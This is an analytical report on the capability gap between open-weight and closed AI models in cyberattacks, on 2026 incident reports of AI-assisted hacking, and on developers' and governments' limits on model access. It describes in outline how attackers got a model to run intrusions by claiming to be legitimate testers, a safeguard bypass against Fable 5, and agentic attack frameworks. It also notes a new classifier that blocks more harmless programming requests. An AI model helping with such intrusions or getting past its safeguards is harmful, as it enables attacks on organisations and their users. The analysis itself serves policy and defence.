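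Another analysis from 2026 used 17 separate benchmarks instead of a combined index. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model passed a threshold to when the first open-weight model did. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later. From about 110 such comparisons, the analysts found a recent lag of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see.

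The difference suggests that developers of open-weight models train more heavily for public tests, or fail to remove test questions from their training text. But some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of one, which could have helped a closed model pass a threshold early and made the lag look longer. Testers also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The result is still consistent with Epoch AI's warning that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its four-month figure may be too low.

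Both methods show the age of abilities that open-weight models have already matched. They cannot show how long the abilities of today's best closed models will remain exclusive, because open-weight models have not yet matched them.

### Lags in cyber ability

Among dangerous fields, computer security has the most detailed measurements. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the first analysis of the lag by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while eight usually require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

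GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives the lag as 4.3 months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. The lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

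AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack by themselves. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, which gives the upper end of AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. AISI considers this result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the security skills for that step or the ability to follow a long plan.

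The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result in its own tests. It rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability and to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability. That puts GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber ability and six months behind overall.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The score depends on how far the model gets, and the last stage lets the attacker run any code on the target.

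| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The US average on ExploitBench was 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but its average does not show that it completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts. The best closed models did so in six or seven of ten. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, although a real network would have defenders who might notice the failed attempts, while the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

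This preliminary comparison used a small set of tests and did not estimate the lag in months, but later results did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 cyber tasks, put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models could handle, measured by how long a person would need, had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

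| Source | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, 2026 only | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
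| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

These figures show different trends. AISI found that the lag in cyber ability had shrunk since 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

### Why the estimates differ

Whether a model appears to lag behind its competitors can depend on the test, even within one field. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but GLM-5.3 scored lower than both on ExploitBench.

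Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the lag over many years with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a limited time. Scores differ little while a test is too hard for every model, and again once all good models score close to 100 per cent. Cloutier and colleagues add that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay for. Open-weight models were therefore not at their most useful when their lag on benchmarks was shortest.

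Broad scores can also hide a model's progress in a particular ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but an independent October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports their conclusion. It describes how GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. These findings are compatible with a longer lag on the cyber index, because the index averages over many tasks and a model can acquire one dangerous skill before it matches the leader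 in the rest.

Most comparisons leave out unreleased closed models. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if there are enough public test results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, the capability was exclusive to the company for seven months, but a lag counted from the release date would be four months.

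The way testers run the models can skew the result in the other direction. To get a model's best performance, testers may need to adjust its instructions, its tools and the number of tokens it can use. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Attackers who have the weights can spend as long as they like on these adjustments, and can also train the model further.

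UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with safeguards switched off to measure their maximum ability, but the public versions have safeguards switched on. An ordinary user may therefore get less help with an attack from a stronger closed model than from a weaker open-weight one. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint test. For an attacker, the lag in usable ability can be shorter than the lag in maximum ability, and in some cases the open-weight model may already be more useful.

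### The cost of equal cyber tasks

Open-weight models also did the same work for less money. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

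GLM-5.2 cost about two-fifths as much as Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. AISI used other companies to host the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed. The comparison also covers only tasks that both models complete easily. On harder tasks, a weaker model may need many attempts and lose its price advantage.

AISI also reports that 100 million tokens of work on a simulated attack costs about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These prices are for equal amounts of text rather than equal results, and V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack as Opus 4.5.

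For a single attempt, a saving of $9 or $12 would hardly affect an attacker's decision. It matters more to someone who wants to search thousands of programs for flaws. At these prices, 10,000 tasks would cost $125,000 with Opus 4.5 and $2,800 with V4-Pro. Defenders checking their own software could save just as much.

Running a large open-weight model privately takes a lot of hardware. At one byte each, the weights of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, as much as the memory of 35 H100 chips. Most people who use such a model will rent it from a hosting company, which can refuse a customer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card lagged the best models by a year or less. If that pattern holds, an ability first becomes available to organisations with a small cluster of chips, and some months later to anyone with a powerful home computer. But small models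 do especially well on benchmarks, so the finding may overstate how soon they can handle long, unfamiliar tasks.

### The dispute over distillation

US officials and some security researchers attribute much of the catching up to distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

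Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, would explain why followers catch up sooner than expected from their budgets. A follower does not have to discover how to solve a hard problem if it can buy thousands of worked solutions from the leader's model. The time it needs then depends less on its training budget and more on how soon the leader lets the public use its model.

The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's cyber results fit the accusation that it was trained on Claude's answers. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little about exploits. A model trained on those answers would have the same uneven abilities.

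The pattern has other possible explanations, however. Moonshot may have spent little effort on training for security tasks. Kratsios also alleged that the company had used advanced NVIDIA chips subject to US export controls, and more computing power would be a separate reason for Kimi K3's progress.

GLM-5.3 is harder to explain this way. Filters are meant to keep knowledge of exploits out of the answers a follower can collect, so either Z.ai taught its model that skill another way or the filters let a good deal through. Z.ai could not easily have copied the skill from Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. Z.ai says all the gains came from post-training, but developers commonly use a stronger model's answers at that stage, so the statement doesn't settle whether Z.ai did the same.

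The dates limit how much distillation can have contributed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, less than two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. That is enough time to collect GPT-5.5's answers and use them in post-training, but it leaves little time to use them in a new pre-training run, which can take months. Z.ai must already have had a strong base model, or been close to finishing one.

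The dispute is also partly about what "distillation" means. Developers often have other models rephrase documents for training, as the developers of Trinity Large did. This transfers less ability than copying a stronger model's solutions to hard problems, but an accusation of distillation can refer to either practice.

A good way to measure the effect of distillation would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with a stronger model's answers and one with an equal amount of other material, and compare the results. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, only Moonshot and Z.ai have the models and training records to do this. The public evidence makes distillation a plausible cause of short lags, but it doesn't show whether distillation saved these companies weeks or many months.

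## What incident reports show about wider access and misuse

A short capability lag means more people can soon use a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show whether they do harm with it. The records are fullest for cyberattacks. In autumn 2026, officials in Britain, Japan and the United States warned of attacks they linked to AI. The agencies most certain that AI played a role gave no numbers. Japan gave detailed numbers, but they don't include whether the attackers used AI.

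### Britain's warning

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a 24 November post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and helps organisations protect their computers, based this on its own observations and on reports from organisations in several sectors. It gave no count, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Companies that track attackers have also noticed a rise, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

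The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools. The model reads the result of one step, chooses the next and continues until it gets in or runs out of options. Security teams built these frameworks to test their own organisations' defences. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network.

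Only three weeks earlier, on 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements may concern different things. The companies were mostly fixing newly discovered errors, while the attacks in the later post relied on familiar weaknesses, such as an access key that somebody had forgotten to delete. The NCSC may also have needed until late November to recognise a change that began in September.

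### Japan's breach counts

Japan's privacy regulator requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists the reports it received about unauthorised access:

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports of leaks affecting more than a million people |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 |
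| May | 163 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 |

The commission received about 52 reports a day in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than six a day in spring. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that the cumulative total is twice Japan's population because many people were affected by more than one leak. The count excludes public bodies, as well as banks, telecoms companies and others that report through a different ministry.

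Some of the October rise may come from more reporting. The table lists incidents by the date they were reported, so an August break-in that a company discovered and reported in October counts towards October. The government also drew attention to the problem that month, when a minister spoke to the press on 6 October and officials sent companies a warning three days later, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Companies that then checked their systems would have found old break-ins as well as new ones.

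One attack can also produce many reports. If a company has a contractor process its data, both may report the same leak. In November, an attack on the service KARTE led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each had filed a report, that attack would have added more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October.

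Even so, attacks probably rose. The commission received more reports of leaks affecting over a million people in those 16 days than in the previous six months, which extra reports of minor incidents cannot explain. Other counts rose too. A private research company found 237 breaches in November, including 52 at providers of online business services. Those providers had accounted for fewer than ten a month until the summer. A separate count of leaks and losses at listed companies and their subsidiaries reached a record in the first ten months of the year, according to ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026).

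Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that the attackers used AI to find targets and break into them, though the commission's table does not mention AI. The office describes attackers who search web systems exhaustively, enter wherever they find an opening and take personal data within a fairly short time. An automated attack would look like this, but a skilled group using older scanning software could leave similar traces. 梅林 (2026), in *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*, reports that the office also found several cases in which the companies had apparently neglected basic precautions.

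### Warnings in the United States

The FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) warns that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police, since at least October. The notice uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order that tells US agencies to use the term (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

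The FBI relied on its own investigations and reports from victims. It did not say which agencies the attackers had targeted or how many attacks there had been, and it announced no arrests. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US government networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools.

Some security companies are turning clients away because they cannot keep up with the number of attacks, which they blame on AI, though others disagree (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). A company that sells protection also has a commercial reason to describe the threat as growing.

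| Who counted | Basis | Number | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Its own observations and reports from organisations | None given | Stated |
| Japan's privacy regulator | Compulsory reports from companies | 830 in 16 days | Not recorded |
| Japan's National Cybersecurity Office | Cases collected from ministries | Large increase in 2026 | Judged highly likely |
| FBI | Investigations and reports from victims | None given | Stated |

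### How attackers obtained models

According to the NCSC, attackers either combine the frameworks with cheap, capable open-weight models or buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. Resellers provide access through accounts or keys they control, so the developer sees the requests but may not know who is sending them.

The NCSC did not say how many attacks used each route. The timing is consistent with open-weight models contributing, because several released between June and August 2026 were only months behind the best closed models on cyber tests. But ARTEX, a new framework, also became available in July, so the dates cannot separate the effect of better models from that of better tools.

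Attackers used ARTEX more than any other framework in November, according to the NCSC, and reportedly used it to break into the European Commission. It was free to download and was withdrawn from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, about 90 per cent of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and security teams, so this isn't a count of attackers. But withdrawing the software clearly did not stop people from installing it, and withdrawing a model's weights after release would not stop people from using them either.

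A third route is an ordinary account with the developer, and the evidence for this comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers got Claude to do most of the work by claiming to be carrying out legitimate security tests. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since early 2024, some of them engaged in fraud or propaganda rather than hacking. It found that they mostly used its models to speed up methods they already knew.

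In these reports, developers can name the model and sometimes describe the attack step by step, which victims usually cannot do. But each developer sees only its own service and decides what to publish. A company that looks hard for misuse will report more of it than one that doesn't, and misuse of open-weight models on private machines never appears in these reports. The number of published cases therefore cannot show which kind of access attackers use most.

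Some AI-driven break-ins are not misuse. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. A victim's records might look much the same whether the break-in came from a criminal or from a test that went wrong.

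### Faster and cheaper attacks

According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks was new, and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. They made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. ThreatRoundup notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

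Speed alone can still cause a lot of harm. Suppose 1,000 companies have each left an access key exposed, and a criminal has time to examine 20 companies a month. The criminal would not find most of the keys for years. With a program that examines all 1,000 companies in a day, the same criminal could do far more damage without any new skill.

The NCSC also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, but many organisations do not follow such practice, as the Japanese cases show. Its finding also covers only attacks that somebody noticed. The frameworks send so many requests that they are easy to detect, and the NCSC warns that future versions may be quieter. Today's counts probably overrepresent noisy attacks, and a later fall could simply mean that attackers had become harder to detect.

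### What tests add to incident counts

Investigators can rarely identify the model behind an attack. The FBI describes signs of automation, such as rapid bursts of requests and quick changes after a failed attempt. Some attackers left the word "artex" in the name their software used to identify itself to websites. Such traces can identify a framework, but the same framework may run on a model the attacker downloaded or one rented from a reseller.

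The counts also lack a comparison group. Nobody can observe how many of the October break-ins would have succeeded without AI. Some attackers would have used older software, some would have attacked fewer companies, and some might not have tried.

A capability test can show which model succeeded, at what cost and under what conditions. In Epoch AI's October test, for example, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A test can also reveal an ability before anyone misuses it. Two models recently solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) advises every organisation to reconsider its risks as a result.

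Such an ability would appear in incident counts only after attackers had obtained it, used it and been caught, but tests cannot measure how many people want to carry out an attack or how well real defenders would respond. For the attacks in autumn 2026, the counts provide the evidence of harm, and the tests provide the evidence that open-weight models could have contributed.

### Biological misuse

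Biological attacks are too rare for incident counts to be useful, so most of the evidence comes from tests of what models can do and trials of how much they help people. In a typical trial, one group of people without specialist training uses a language model and the internet, while another such group has only the internet. Researchers compare how well the two groups plan or carry out laboratory tasks. The evidence on cyberattacks lacks such a comparison.

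Leading models have done better than most specialists on written questions about problems in the laboratory. But in a large laboratory trial published in early 2026, novices with access to models were not clearly more likely to complete the whole series of tasks, though they seemed to get further with some of them. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the much stronger models available now.

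Rare successes are also hard to measure in trials. If four of 75 people succeed without a model, a model that doubled the success rate would produce about eight successes in a second group of 75. That difference could easily arise by chance, yet a doubling would matter a great deal if the task were a step towards a weapon. A trial with novices cannot show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

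According to the International AI Safety Report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than evidence of harm, but waiting for such evidence would be a poor policy because a single successful attack could kill many people.

### Benefits for defenders

Defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by November 2026, and the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in its core in a month. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

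These figures have the same weakness as the attack counts. A fixed flaw is not necessarily a prevented attack, because attackers might never have found it. A fix also protects users only once they install it. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes the NCSC's advice to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, which will take a lot of work in organisations with many old systems. Until they finish, attackers can use the published fixes to locate flaws in systems that haven't been updated.

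David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Mistakes are also worse for defenders. A hospital harms itself if its automated defence wrongly shuts down its patient records, whereas an attacker whose program fails at one company can try another.

Some of the defensive benefit does not depend on wide access. A few large software companies could find many flaws in their own products with a model that only they could use. Wide access matters more to small organisations and volunteer programmers, who are unlikely to be among a model developer's selected partners. It can also matter in an emergency, as when Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July intrusion into its systems.

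## Cases in which developers and governments limited access

Developers have sometimes held back a model or chosen who could use it, and in 2026 the US government began doing the same. Two early restrictions ended permanently when other people trained an equivalent model or copied the weights. The 2026 cases involve hosted models, which a company can switch off within hours but may be unable to switch off for only some users.

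### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly fluent text. OpenAI published only a version with 124 million weights and withheld the full model, the training text and the training code. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam.

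OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November, after restricting it for almost nine months. During that time, outside researchers studied how convincing people found the generated text and how well software could detect it.

By then, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, had already published a model of the same size, in August. They had followed OpenAI's published description to collect similar text, and they estimated that the computing cost about $50,000, roughly what it had cost to train GPT-2. Withholding the weights had delayed a replica by about six months, because the description was enough for others to repeat the work and a small team could afford the computing. Replicating a leading model would now cost far more.

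In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this does not show that the delay prevented misuse. The replica had also been available for more than ten weeks without obvious harm, so the model may have been less useful to propagandists than OpenAI had feared.

### The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies and company laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use. Meta gave approved applicants the complete files, so limiting access depended on every recipient keeping them private.

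Meta's limits on who could download the weights of its LLaMA model lasted a week. On 3 March 2023, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users copy files from one another, so there was no central site to close. Meta asked websites to remove the files, which made them harder to find but did not affect copies already on private computers.

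Checking applicants makes each recipient less likely to leak a model's weights, but the total risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of 1,000 recipients has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

Within two weeks of the leak of Meta's LLaMA models, a programmer had got the smallest one to run on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to turn the same model into a chatbot by training it on answers from an OpenAI model. In July 2023, Meta let anyone who accepted its licence download the successor, Llama 2, and most companies could use it commercially.

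The leak showed how quickly a file can spread, but it is poor evidence of harm, since other large models were already free to download and nobody could easily tell which model had produced a piece of spam.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model ran on hosted systems, and no one received its weights. These organisations were meant to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. In tests, Mythos Preview discovered thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers and solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, according to AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026).

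According to the wiki, which cites Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal, the Trump administration told Anthropic on 30 April that it opposed a plan to admit about 70 more organisations. The programme grew anyway, reaching roughly 200 members in more than 15 countries by early June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. About 150 of them had joined in a single expansion.

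A small group from a private online forum reportedly had uninvited access to Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it, but did not use it for cybersecurity. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. Every partner and supplier with access adds another set of accounts to protect, so a programme with 200 members is harder to secure than one with 50.

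Glasswing also could not keep the ability rare. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos by 5 May, about a month after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 was available to ordinary customers, though with safeguards, so the defenders in Glasswing had a head start of a few weeks over them. How many attacks this head start prevented depends on how many flaws the defenders fixed in that time and whether attackers would have found the same ones.

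### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI announced a similar programme, Daybreak, on 11 May, with launch partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It has three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Security teams can use the same model with fewer refusals once OpenAI has checked their identity and work. A smaller group of trusted defenders gets a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

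Glasswing kept a model from the public, while Daybreak mostly varies how much help a widely available model gives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that approved users face fewer blocks on tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities, but the model still restricts requests that could lead to real harm.

On 22 June, OpenAI launched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, still as a limited release. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world*, it scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, the test of known software flaws, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent. On this test, at least, the model that everyone could use already had most of the ability. OpenAI's control therefore depended on whether its safeguards worked and whether it could tell defenders from attackers, which benchmark scores don't measure.

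### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to Glasswing partners, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic expected the classifiers to be triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

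Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, also lost access, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

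Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Quartz (2026), however, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access, using a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9.58 p.m., and the next request failed at 9.59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

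Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day, after the public had been without it for nearly three weeks. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, as it had been before the order.

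### The dispute over the directive

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Lutnick did not explain in the letter why this justified the restriction, but he cited a power to control new technologies essential to national security, and another that applies when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

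The government's concern had some basis in Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world, and only safeguards separated it from the public version. The company also accepted that perfect safeguards were probably impossible and that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak, or bypass, that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official could reasonably conclude from these statements that foreign intelligence services would look for such a bypass and might not report it. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had itself supplied the legal case by advertising its product as a munition (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

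In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing specific to Mythos. When it later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic warned that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general rule. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

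Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic's tests concern what this bypass had revealed, while the government may have worried about what the next one would reveal. No agreed scale existed for either. Anthropic has since proposed one, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that scores a bypass on four points:

| Criterion | A bypass is more serious if it |
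|---|---|
| Capability gain | gives help well beyond what other tools already provide |
| Breadth | works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | needs little skill and few attempts |
| Discoverability | is widely known or easy to find |

Anthropic says Amazon's method would score low on the first two. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests for help with programming more often. Anthropic says that government researchers who tested its old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong.

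Lawyers questioned the directive's legal basis. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring export licences, for instance for chips bound for particular Chinese customers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two other novelties in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors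 thought the department lacked that power.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence, but it objects that a rule aimed at particular countries became a worldwide ban. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

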